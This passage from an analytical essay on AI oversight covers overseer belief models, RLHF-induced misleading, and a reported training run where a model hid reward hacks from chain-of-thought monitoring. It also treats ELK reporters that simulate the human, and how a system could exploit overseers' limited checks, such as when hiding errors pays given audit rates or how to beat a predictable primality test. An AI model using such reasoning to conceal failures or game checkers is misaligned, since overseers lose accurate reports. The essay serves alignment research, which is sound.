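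They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small mistake in the assumed beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values. Where there is ambiguity, modelling her beliefs can make things worse. In one of their examples, some values fit all her feedback but lead to a worse policy than maximising J_obs.

The overseer's cells in the three-world model showed that no verdict based on the log could separate w1 from w3. Her verdicts can also leave her values ambiguous, since an outsider who knows all her beliefs and sees every verdict she would give may still be unable to tell whether she minds concealment.

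### Approximate models of the overseer

No developer has a table of the probabilities that an overseer assigns to every possible run. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) takes a more realistic approach, assuming that people judge work by a limited number of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. Each feature has a true strength in each run, and the overseer forms a belief about that strength from what she observes. The true return is the sum of the values she places on the features, weighted by their true strengths, while her rating weights them by the strengths she believes they have. This covers overseers who see everything but misjudge it, as well as those who lack information.

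In one example, a person rates four blocks of code. She misses a vulnerability in one and sees none in the other three. Her ratings therefore contain no information about how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards them would fit the ratings as well as the true one does. The developers can fix this by adding a fifth block in which she notices a vulnerability, and which she otherwise considers identical to the block whose vulnerability she missed. If she rates the fifth block at −9 and the other at 1, a vulnerability must be worth −10 to her. The developers can then correct the other block's rating from 1 to −9, even though she never finds its vulnerability.

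This correction depends on someone or something else knowing that the flaw is there. The theory assumes that the developers know both the true features of every run and the overseer's beliefs about them. In difficult tasks, the developers usually need the most help determining the true features.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement with *belief model covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce both the true returns and the ratings that result from any values the other allows. The developers can then use a model that covers the overseer's without knowing her actual features. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values in it that fit her feedback give the correct returns.

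A covering model can be much more flexible than the true one, but it is always at least as ambiguous because it allows more explanations of the same feedback. In an example on a small square grid, a model that allowed different rewards for mirror-image positions left some ambiguity. Restricting the model to rewards that treat rotated and reflected positions alike removed the ambiguity, and the restricted model still covered the overseer.

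For practical use, they propose taking both parts of the model from large AI models. The internal activations of a capable model that reads the whole run would stand for the true features. A second set of activations would stand for what the overseer believes, and they suggest three sources for it:

- the same model, given only what the overseer sees;
- the same model, with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator;
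- an earlier and less capable version of the model, which might overlook the same things as she does.

This works only if a single linear translation turns the first set of activations into the true features and the second into the overseer's believed features. The first source is plausible only if her mistakes come entirely from missing information. The second may fail because a model told to think like a person could imitate that person's answers while its activations still tracked the truth. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they did not test it. The overseer also has to recognise each harmful feature at least sometimes, because otherwise her ratings contain no information about it.

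### Evidence from training

Experiments with artificial overseers have produced the predicted behaviour. Lang and Forré describe one from 2024 in which the overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond (good) or a ghost (bad). The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared to be complete.

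Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long text or a programming problem was correct, and compared the judgements before and after RLHF. The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18.3 on the programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed all the tests people wrote for them.

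In the model's terms, J_obs rose while J did not, and cases of B_O p ∧ ¬p, where the overseer believes something false, became more common. The time limit kept the judges from gathering evidence that would have exposed many of the errors. Current systems are far more capable than the ones in this study, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

A more recent case involves the reasoning that models write before they answer. Developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over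 the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by how often it used such words would see a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more and hiding it about four times as often.

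The reasoning played the same role here as the log did in the CUDA example. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, but it would lose the shortcut's reward only by giving it up. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. But a comparable run gives the explanation some support, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant when the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Dragan and Popa present the incident as a reason for Google's practice of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

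That practice protects the evidence from only one kind of pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Better pretraining also lets models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. Control over reasoning and the ability to do without it are imperfect measures of how well developers can monitor a model, but OpenAI concludes from them that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

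### What a second level of belief would add

Unlike belief logic, this model can express that a system pursues the overseer's belief instead of the truth, by comparing J_obs with J across everything a policy might do. In other respects it is less expressive. It includes the overseer's beliefs about what happened, but not her beliefs about the system's mind or the system's beliefs about her. It also leaves out reports, because the observations depend only on the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues mention but set aside the case of a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. The model therefore cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

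One level of belief, the overseer's own, may be enough to predict the result of training on a fixed overseer, because training can produce a policy that exploits her beliefs even if the system doesn't represent them. A second level, the system's beliefs about hers, becomes useful when the system faces a new overseer or a new rule and has to work out what it can do without being caught. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) covers beliefs of this kind, in particular a system's beliefs about being caught.

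In the CUDA example, suppose the overseer sometimes audits a run and finds any hidden failure. As before, r is 1 and her suspicion of an unaudited silent log is 50%. A logged failure has an apparent return of −4, an unaudited hidden failure −2, and an audited hidden failure −5. Hiding a failure therefore has an expected return of −2 − 3a, where a is the chance of an audit. This is better than the −4 for logging it as long as a is below two thirds.

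A system that plans ahead will act on its own estimate of a. If the overseer audits 90% of runs and the system thinks she audits half, it will hide errors and usually be caught. If she audits 10% and the system thinks she audits 80%, it will report every error, although it could conceal most of them. In the second case its record is perfect, but its honesty depends on a false belief about her. Once it learns the real audit rate, it has a reason to start hiding errors, even though its goal and her behaviour have not changed.

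An overseer who wants to know whether good behaviour will last therefore needs a correct belief about what the system believes about her. In the logic, a formula of depth 2 or more expresses this belief, and a probabilistic model requires a distribution over the system's probabilities. She can avoid some of this work by making the true audit rate high enough and letting the system know it, since an honest record then no longer depends on the system being mistaken about the rate.

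Lang and colleagues suggest letting the overseer ask the system about whatever she cannot see, as another way to avoid modelling her beliefs. But the answers then become part of her evidence, and if training rewards the answers she finds convincing, J and J_obs can diverge again.

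## Answers that fit both the truth and the overseer's belief

Asking the system about what the overseer cannot see helps only if its answers reflect what it believes. Training might instead teach it to give the answers she would have reached on her own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting the honest answers, known as ELK. Knowledge is latent if the system uses it without reporting it.

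Their example is a vault that guards a diamond, with an AI in control of its many devices. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the camera's pictures so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would then record. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos would be rated highly. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the raters must rely on the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks as good as one in which the diamond is safe.

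To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably must infer that someone has put a picture there. To use this information, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

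### Two reporters with the same training record

Suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Training could produce either of two reporters:

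- The **direct translator** works out the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude.

If we treat the predictor as the system A, the direct translator answers "yes" to a question about p when B_A p is true, and the human simulator does so when B_O p is true. The overseer supplies the training answers, and developers ask only questions on which she has a firm opinion. The number of training errors is then:

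*Human simulator: 0*

*Direct translator: the number of training cases where B_A p and B_O p differ*

The direct translator can therefore match the human simulator's score but never exceed it. They tie if p, B_A p and B_O p agree in every training case. After training, they give different answers only where B_A p and B_O p differ. If the system is right about p, those are exactly the cases where the overseer is wrong.

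The installation example shows this on a small scale. The question is whether the software is installed.

| World | Direct translator | Human simulator | Overseer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: installed, clean log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| w2: failed, error in log | No | No | No |
| w3: failed, error hidden | No | Yes | Yes |

Training on w1 and w2 cannot separate the two reporters. Adding w3 labeled with the overseer's answer makes matters worse, because that label counts the direct translator's correct answer as an error.

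Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem for each situation. They call an agent an *evaluation simulator* if it reports the evaluator's best guess, whether or not the evaluator is human. An agent is *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward however the circumstances change. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

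The second theorem assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, and it does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training is not indifferent, because gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, reaches some solutions more easily than others. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find. Developers could try to separate the reporters with better training cases, or make training favor the direct translator even when both fit.

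### Better answers from better-informed people

Suppose the person who planned the tampering supplies the training answer. The camera's software has 100 flaws that a human could discover. The planner thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the answer wrong, and the direct translator will get it right.

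But a reporter could also answer correctly by simulating a more careful observer who checks for all 100 flaws. That observer would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more, but the reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the training process can produce. Each improvement to the overseer also gives the human simulator a better overseer to imitate. Improving the overseer solves the problem only if she comes to understand everything relevant that the predictor has learned, which could cost far more than training the predictor.

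### Penalising the wrong reporter

A *regulariser* is an extra penalty or reward that steers training towards some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Penalising complexity might favour the direct translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which needs a model of human reasoning. But the dictionary may have to grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning does not, so the human simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough.

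Another regulariser penalises a reporter for waiting until the predictor has computed the video, which it does last. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. But a robber might first hack the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the hack, the predictor can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter penalised for waiting could then report what people will believe.

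In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had published the original report, offered prizes for solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 to 56 of them. Several proposals suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. If two situations produce the same video but the diamond is missing in only one, the human simulator gives the same answer in both, unlike the direct translator.

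The counterexample is a reporter that randomises its answers. It works out how likely a human who saw the video would consider each possibility, then chooses one using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. If the human would see a 10% chance of theft, it reports a theft in about a tenth of such cases, regardless of whether one occurred. Its answers vary enough to satisfy the regulariser. It also makes no errors in training, where the human is certain and there is only one possibility to choose.

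Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be hard to use for this, but a reporter could encode information for the second AI in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to the better versions of this idea because defeating them also required assuming that the reporter can find an efficient code.

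### The argument that truth is too cheap

A deeper objection comes from logic. In *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, posted on the Alignment Forum in November 2022, a writer with the username c.trout argues that even a guarantee of honest translation would not solve the problem. In logic, an *interpretation* links the words of a language to a collection of objects, and it is a *model* of a set of sentences if it makes all of them true. The argument has four premises:

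1. Training a reporter amounts to searching the predictor's network for an interpretation of English that makes the teacher's answers true.
2. The teacher's answers are the only feedback. The predictor cannot object that it meant something else, as a speaker of a foreign language could.
3. Many interpretations make the same answers true, and there are likely to be more of them in a larger network.
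4. Some of the wrong interpretations continue to fit when the teacher gives new answers.

If the premises are right, a reporter can translate faithfully according to its own definitions and still be wrong about the diamond. Because the reporter can choose the model, it can easily give an answer that is true in that model.

A calculation supports the third premise. A network with ten on-off features has 1,024 possible states. If the teacher's answers settle whether "the diamond is safe" is true in 100 of them, there are still 2⁹²⁴ ways to assign answers to the other 924. Almost all of these assignments are arbitrary, and more data or a preference for simplicity would eliminate them, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth premise.

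Its chief example is the "Gödelizer", named after Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model. The Gödelizer predicts what the teacher would say, then constructs an interpretation of the network that makes that answer true. At w3 it would predict the answer "installed" and define "installed" to fit the network's current state. Its answers would always match the teacher's, and it would count as an honest translator under its own definitions.

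c.trout concludes that developers should aim for the *intended* interpretation, and that the reporter should say what the predictor believes, whether or not it is true. A reporter that aimed at the truth itself would have to do a great deal of science. It would also conceal the predictor's mistakes by correcting them, when the purpose was to learn what the predictor thinks. The post suggests training the reporter to imitate experts in interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. It also suggests tracking each of the predictor's concepts from when it first forms, because a word's history can help to fix its meaning. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846.

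### Testing the premises

The Gödelizer is a weak example of the fourth premise because, after predicting the teacher's answer, it does extra work to construct an interpretation that leaves the answer unchanged. Training that favours small or fast reporters would remove this step and leave an ordinary human simulator. The post concedes that the example sounds contrived and suggests that a reporter might learn to construct suitable interpretations without predicting the teacher first, but leaves this as a question for research. The example still establishes that requiring a reporter to use a dictionary does not rule out human simulation.

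The second premise is true of training on answers alone, but developers can also test the network directly. Christiano and colleagues list informal signs that a network knows a fact. One is that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the network performs well because of this. Suppose a feature seems to represent whether the software is installed. If developers switch that feature off, the network should predict that the program will not start, even though the log is still clean. Switching off a feature that represented a clean log would change different predictions, so this test can reveal a bad translation.

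But these tests can also be too easy to pass. One common version compares a network with an algorithm that it might be carrying out. *Parasite Features* (2026) explains that researchers take an internal value from the network's run on one input and insert it into its run on another. The strictest form requires the network's output to match the algorithm's after the same swap, for every pair of inputs. Other forms let researchers re-express the network's internal state first, in case it encodes the information indirectly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a match always exists if there is no limit on how complicated this re-expression can be. In its experiments, flexible re-expressions produced matches even in networks that could not do the task.

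Causal tests therefore need a limit on how complex the translation can be. The third premise still holds in this form, and the problem with the complexity penalty returns, because the correct translation from a very large predictor may itself be complicated. A limit strict enough to exclude spurious matches could also exclude the direct translator.

The conclusion about beliefs is less controversial than the post's title suggests. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the system knows a better one. But developers cannot ignore truth, because it helps determine what the system's beliefs are about. Abram Demski notes in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) that for a learner judged only by its predictions, the obvious definition of truth is correct prediction of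 observations. He calls this definition solipsistic because it leaves out the truth of statements about external objects. By that standard, "the diamond is safe" might mean only "the camera will show a diamond".

An honest report of a false belief would also leave the overseer mistaken, so eliciting beliefs protects her from lies and half-truths but not from shared honest errors.

### Representations that are not beliefs

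Even with the right dictionary, a reporter might read the wrong part of the network. Derek Shiller raised this problem in *Two Challenges for ELK* (2022). A system that guards a diamond may keep track of what the thief and a security guard think, and what some well-informed observer would think. Each of these representations may contain the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" without the system believing it.

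Let C be an imaginary observer with access to all the system's sensors. The system represents C's opinion, B_A B_C p, as well as its own, B_A p. If the two agree throughout training, a reporter that reads out C's opinion will have a perfect training record, but it will mislead the overseer when C would be wrong. This reporter doesn't simulate the overseer, so a penalty aimed at human simulation might not affect it. Shiller also considers a system made of several specialised parts, each with its own opinions. The reporter might learn to report the opinion of one part that is usually right, as someone might predict a US Senate vote by asking a swing senator.

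Shiller's description of belief suggests a reply. A system relies on its beliefs when it makes decisions, so changing B_A p should change what it does to protect the diamond. Changing B_A B_C p should change its behavior only where C's opinion matters. This distinction is clear in principle, but it may weaken if the system uses C's opinion as a quick way to form its own. Experiments are needed to determine whether probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, can find beliefs in existing models.

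Some beliefs may have no representation of their own, so the reporter has to infer them. Shiller compares a reporter that infers too freely to a student who writes a book report without reading several of the chapters.

### What belief logic takes as given

Belief logic can express both reporters' policies if it includes quantifiers over statements. But those policies can be evaluated in a Kripke model only after someone has decided which worlds make p true and which worlds are compatible with the system's beliefs at each world, and the dispute is about how to decide this for a neural network.

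Suppose the system's network has two features. One is on at w1 and off at w2 and w3. The other is on at w1 and w3 and off at w2. At w3 the system reports that the software is installed. Researchers want to know whether this is a lie, but they have studied the network only at w1 and w2, where the two features agree.

| Feature taken as the belief that p | System's arrow from w3 | What holds at w3 | Verdict on the report |
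|---|---|---|---|
| On at w1 only | w3 → w3 | S_A p ∧ B_A ¬p | Lie |
| On at w1 and w3 | w3 → w1 | S_A p ∧ B_A p | Honest error |

Both sets of arrows satisfy all the KD45 axioms, and in the second set the system's arrows are the same as the original overseer's. The network and its report are identical in both rows. The researchers can't use the axioms or the training record to choose between the two sets, so they would need further evidence, such as the effect of switching each feature off.

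The logic also assumes that p means the same thing to both agents. Friedl and colleagues make a similar assumption by giving the system and the world the same variables, and they acknowledge that this sets aside *ontology mismatch*, where the system's concepts do not correspond to the overseer's. c.trout illustrates the problem with a lump of jade in a vault in 1763, a century before anyone knew that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the predictor foresees that a chemical process will turn the owner's jadeite into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade will still be there, "yes" is true and sincere, but it omits a change that might matter to him and that he has no words to ask about. A model whose basic facts include "there is jade in the vault", but nothing more specific, also omits this change.

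### The research programme in 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Nobody has found a method that works in every case. Friedl and colleagues have since stated the difficulty precisely, but they offer no solution.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved from training reporters to explaining predictors. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the aim as distinguishing predictions that the diamond will remain from predictions that it will only appear to remain. The predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one in front of it. If researchers could write down that explanation, they could check whether it also accounts for a new prediction. It would not account for one that depended on a tampered camera.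 This check would warn the overseer without translating the predictor's concepts into hers. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) identifies finding sufficiently specific explanations as the main technical risk. The approach has since received detailed criticism, and LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* index includes three posts by David Matolcsi from spring 2025 on obstacles in ARC's agenda.

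Explanation is still ARC's central goal. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its returning executive director, Paul Christiano, describes a plan to explain why a network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train against any predicted bad behavior. This could reveal that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

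Others still try to influence the reporter through its training data. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on feedback from several levels of oversight and tells it which level applies. At deployment, developers ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. In 2022, ARC considered a similar proposal, with evaluators numbered from least to most careful. It objected that a model could learn how each numbered evaluator behaves and then respond badly to a number that no real evaluator had. The same could happen with an ideal evaluator, since none of the training feedback came from one. This objection concerns the worst case, so the method may still work on current models.

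## Logical omniscience: overseers who miss what follows from what they know

Most of the overseer's mistakes so far have come from missing evidence, as at w3. But she can also have all the evidence and fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

Suppose an agent has to supply a large prime number for a program. It submits 2⁶⁷ − 1 and reports that this number is prime. The overseer can read all 21 digits, and she knows what a prime number is. Mathematicians long accepted the claim, but it is false:

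*2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287*

The agent has hidden nothing. A more detailed log would not help the overseer, because what she lacks is a calculation.

People make such mistakes on much easier problems. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, cites a study in which 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got the price wrong.

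Parikh calls a person *incomplete* if she fails to endorse something that follows from what she endorses, and *incoherent* if she denies it. An overseer who accepts the rules of arithmetic but is not sure whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime is incomplete. If she insists that it is prime, she is incoherent, because those rules imply that it is not.

### Why standard belief logic excludes the mistake

Let m stand for "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime". Arithmetic is the same at every possible world, so m is false at all of them. In KD45 at least one arrow leaves the actual world, and m is false at the world where it ends, so B_O m is false whatever the overseer has seen. B_O ¬m is true, so she cannot be undecided about m either. She also believes that 193,707,721 divides 2⁶⁷ − 1, because that is true at every world.

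An agent is *logically omniscient* if it believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs. Solaki (2017) points out in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* that even the brightest mathematician can know the axioms of set theory without knowing all their consequences, and that players who can see the whole state of a game do not always find the winning strategy. Changing the conditions on the arrows would not remove logical omniscience, because agents in every Kripke model believe all the consequences of their beliefs.

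This idealisation leads to wrong conclusions about oversight. If some evidence e implies ¬p, the overseer believes ¬p after a truthful announcement of e, so a system that showed her everything could never mislead her. The idealisation also makes the system logically omniscient, which rules out honest mistakes in mathematics. B_A ¬m is therefore true, and the system's report that the number is prime fits the formula for a lie.

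We could instead treat m as an ordinary basic fact, true at some worlds and false at others, like "the software is installed". The overseer's arrow could then lead to a world where m is true. But the two factors still multiply to 2⁶⁷ − 1 there, so that world is impossible. Halpern and Pucella compare four repairs for logical omniscience, one of which is to allow such worlds.

### Four repairs

| Approach | The overseer believes φ if | When she believes m |
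|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | φ is on a list of her beliefs | m is on the list |
| Awareness | φ is true at every world she considers possible, and she is aware of φ | Never, if she considers at least one world possible |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Her procedure answers "Yes" to φ | The procedure answers "Yes" to m |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true at every world she considers possible, including worlds that break the laws of logic or arithmetic | m is true at all of those worlds |

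The simplest approach, the syntactic one, gives each world a list of the sentences the overseer believes there. The list can contain m, both m and ¬m, or nothing. The list records her mistake but doesn't explain it, and whoever writes it must already know what she believes.

The awareness approach keeps ordinary worlds and adds a list of the statements the overseer can have in mind. She can believe only statements on the list, so if ¬m is missing, she does not believe it. This could describe an overseer who has never considered whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 has factors. But the approach cannot represent an overseer who mistakenly believes m, because m is false at every world and adding it to the list does not change that.

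The filter can also let through conclusions that a person has not drawn. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness*, describe two students who have to say whether an angle in a diagram is 30 degrees. The answer follows from three facts that both have learned, but one student does not have the rule about exterior angles in mind. In the older awareness logic, she still counts as knowing the answer, because it follows from what she has learned and the question has made her aware of it. By the same reasoning, being asked "Is this program safe?" could be enough for an overseer to count as knowing the answer.

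Kubono and Tojo therefore assume that a person cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in statements she is unaware of. The student then cannot rule out a world where the angle is not 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge in their model still requires a statement to be true at every ordinary world she considers possible, so it does not cover a false belief like m. They also set aside limits on search, such as when a chess player knows all the rules but misses a checkmate.

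Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, use topics instead of lists. In their logic, someone is ignorant whether φ if she does not grasp what φ is about, or if she considers both φ and ¬φ possible. King William III could know that England could avoid a war with France and still be ignorant about nuclear war, because he did not grasp that topic. But an overseer who understands prime numbers and considers only ordinary worlds meets neither condition, so she does not count as ignorant whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime.

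Algorithmic knowledge replaces the test on worlds with a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for each statement. Suppose the overseer's procedure tries every possible divisor from 2 to one million and returns "Yes" if none divides the number. It returns "Yes" for m, the false statement that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, because the number's smallest divisor above 1 is 193,707,721. She would get the same result from a table of primes that wrongly included the number.

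If the model includes impossible worlds, she can consider a world where m is true even though arithmetic rules it out. If she considers both that world and an ordinary one, where m is false, she is undecided about m. Halpern and Pucella find this the natural way to describe someone who has not worked out whether a number is prime. If m is true at every world she considers, she believes it.

The hard part is choosing the impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella suggest generating them from a loose description of the situation. If an overseer wants to know which of k numbers are prime, we can start with all 2ᵏ ways of labelling them "prime" or "composite". Only one labelling is possible, but she does not know which. She can rule out some with a simple test, and more if she has more time to calculate. Once someone shows her the two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, she can multiply them and discard every world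 where m is true.

The same method can represent an overseer who approves inconsistent rules. In one of their examples, a policy permits female students to play sports and forbids female faculty to play. If a woman is both a student and a faculty member, the policy both permits and forbids her to play. An overseer who approved the policy without thinking of this case would be treating an impossible world as possible.

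### Any beliefs at all, but no laws of belief

The four approaches are equally expressive in one sense. For any finite set F of sentences and any logically consistent set G of sentences, each approach has a model in which the overseer believes exactly the sentences in F and all the sentences in G are true. For example, if F contains only m and G contains only ¬m, she believes only m, which is false.

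Halpern and Pucella's proof shows how even an awareness model can do this. The overseer in that model considers no world possible, so every statement counts as true at all the worlds she considers, and the awareness list alone determines her beliefs. In the impossible-worlds model, she considers a single world, where exactly the sentences in F are true. The other two models need only a suitable list or procedure.

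They also prove that, with this much freedom, the only laws left are those of ordinary propositional logic, so axioms K, D, 4 and 5 are no longer valid. The overseer can believe "p and q" without believing p. She also escapes the theorem B_O(B_O p → p), which prevented her from doubting her own beliefs, but only because nothing about her beliefs is guaranteed any more, and no one can predict some of them from the others.

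The equivalence fails if she must consider at least one ordinary world possible. All her beliefs must then be true together at that world. This requirement excludes m from both awareness models and impossible-worlds models, however many impossible worlds she also considers. It does not affect the syntactic and algorithmic approaches, which define belief without reference to worlds.

The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches then also differ from each other. In an awareness model, the overseer can believe that she believes p without believing p, because what she is aware of can vary between the actual world and the worlds she considers possible. This cannot happen in an impossible-worlds model. If she must also consider the actual world possible, as in S5, all her beliefs are true in both approaches.

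Adding probabilities widens the difference between impossible-worlds models and awareness models. Suppose she considers one ordinary world, where m is false, and one impossible world, where m is true, and gives the impossible world a probability of 99%. She is then 99% sure of m, although she doesn't fully believe it. In an awareness model, m has a probability of zero, because only ordinary worlds receive any probability. With impossible worlds, however, some laws again fail to hold, this time laws of probability. Her probabilities for φ and ¬φ can add up to more or less than 1, and the only general restriction on each is that it lies between 0 and 1.

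### The overseer as a procedure

Of the four approaches, algorithmic knowledge best fits an evaluator. A reviewer, a set of automated tests or a grading model receives a claim and returns a verdict. The reward depends on that verdict, not on what a perfect reasoner would have concluded from the same evidence. Let X_O φ mean "the overseer's procedure answers 'Yes' to φ".

A procedure is *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when φ is true at every world the overseer considers possible, and "No" only when φ is false at one of them. The search for divisors up to one million is unsound because it wrongly accepts 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime. The overseer could make it sound by answering "?" whenever she finds no divisor and the number is too large for the search to settle, but then she could never accept a prime much above a trillion. Answering "?" to everything is also sound, so a sound procedure can still be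 useless.

Halpern and Pucella have applied this framework to security, where it describes attackers who can decrypt messages if they have the key but cannot break the encryption. In that setting the attacker's limits protect the defender. In oversight the overseer is the one with limits, and a system can exploit them if:

*K_A(¬p ∧ X_O p)*

In words, the system knows that p is false and that the overseer's procedure answers "Yes" to p. The system does not have to know how the procedure works. It may be unsure whether she searches for divisors up to one million or consults a faulty table, but if both methods lead her to accept 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime, it still knows that she will.

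The exact wording of a claim can also matter, because procedures work on sentences. The claim "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" implies "193,707,721 does not divide 2⁶⁷ − 1", but the overseer's procedure might return "Yes" for the first and, after a single division, "No" for the second. A system that chooses which claims to submit can avoid the ones she can easily check. She can respond by choosing the questions herself, if she knows which ones to ask.

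For mathematical claims, the operator K_A overstates what the system knows. Since m is false at every world, K_A ¬m holds even if the system has never looked for factors. We must therefore also describe the system's reasoning by a procedure, writing X_A φ for "the system's procedure answers 'Yes' to φ". The system can then make an honest mathematical error, where S_A m, X_A m and X_O m are all true but m is false. The deliberate exploit requires X_A ¬m and X_A X_O m instead.

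### Procedures that sometimes err

*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the approach to procedures that make random choices, modeled as coin tosses. Such a procedure can give different answers to the same question, so X_O φ has no fixed truth value. Halpern and Pucella therefore treat the results of the tosses as an additional input. Once the results are fixed, the answer is fixed too, and the probability of a "Yes" is the probability of getting results that produce it.

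One of their examples is Michael Rabin's primality test from 1980. To test a number n, the procedure picks a smaller number a at random and does a quick calculation with the two. No choice of a reveals a problem if n is prime, but at least half the choices do if n is composite. The procedure answers "No" if its choice reveals a problem and "Yes" otherwise, so a "No" is conclusive but a "Yes" is not.

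A procedure is *(α, β)-reliable* for φ if it answers "Yes" with a probability of at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false. Halpern and Pucella measure how strongly an answer supports φ on a scale from 0 to 1, where ½ favours neither φ nor ¬φ. For a "Yes", the weight is at least:

*α / (α + β)*

| Procedure for "n is prime" | α | β | Guaranteed weight of a "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin's test, one run | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
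| Rabin's test, ten independent runs that must all succeed | 1 | 1/1,024 | 0.999 |
| Search for divisors up to one million | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The search for divisors catches most composite numbers, but β is the worst case over all false claims, and the search always accepts 2⁶⁷ − 1. An agent that can choose which number to submit can look for one that the search misses. Rabin's test offers more protection because its bound holds for every composite number, and the randomness is in the choice of a.

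This protection disappears if the system can predict a. The test uses powers of a, and 2⁶⁷ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2⁶⁷ − 1, so an overseer who always used a = 2 would accept this composite number as prime every time. Unlimited attempts also weaken the test. If a composite number passes half the time and the agent may resubmit it until it passes, the probability that it passes at least once in ten attempts is 1,023 in 1,024.

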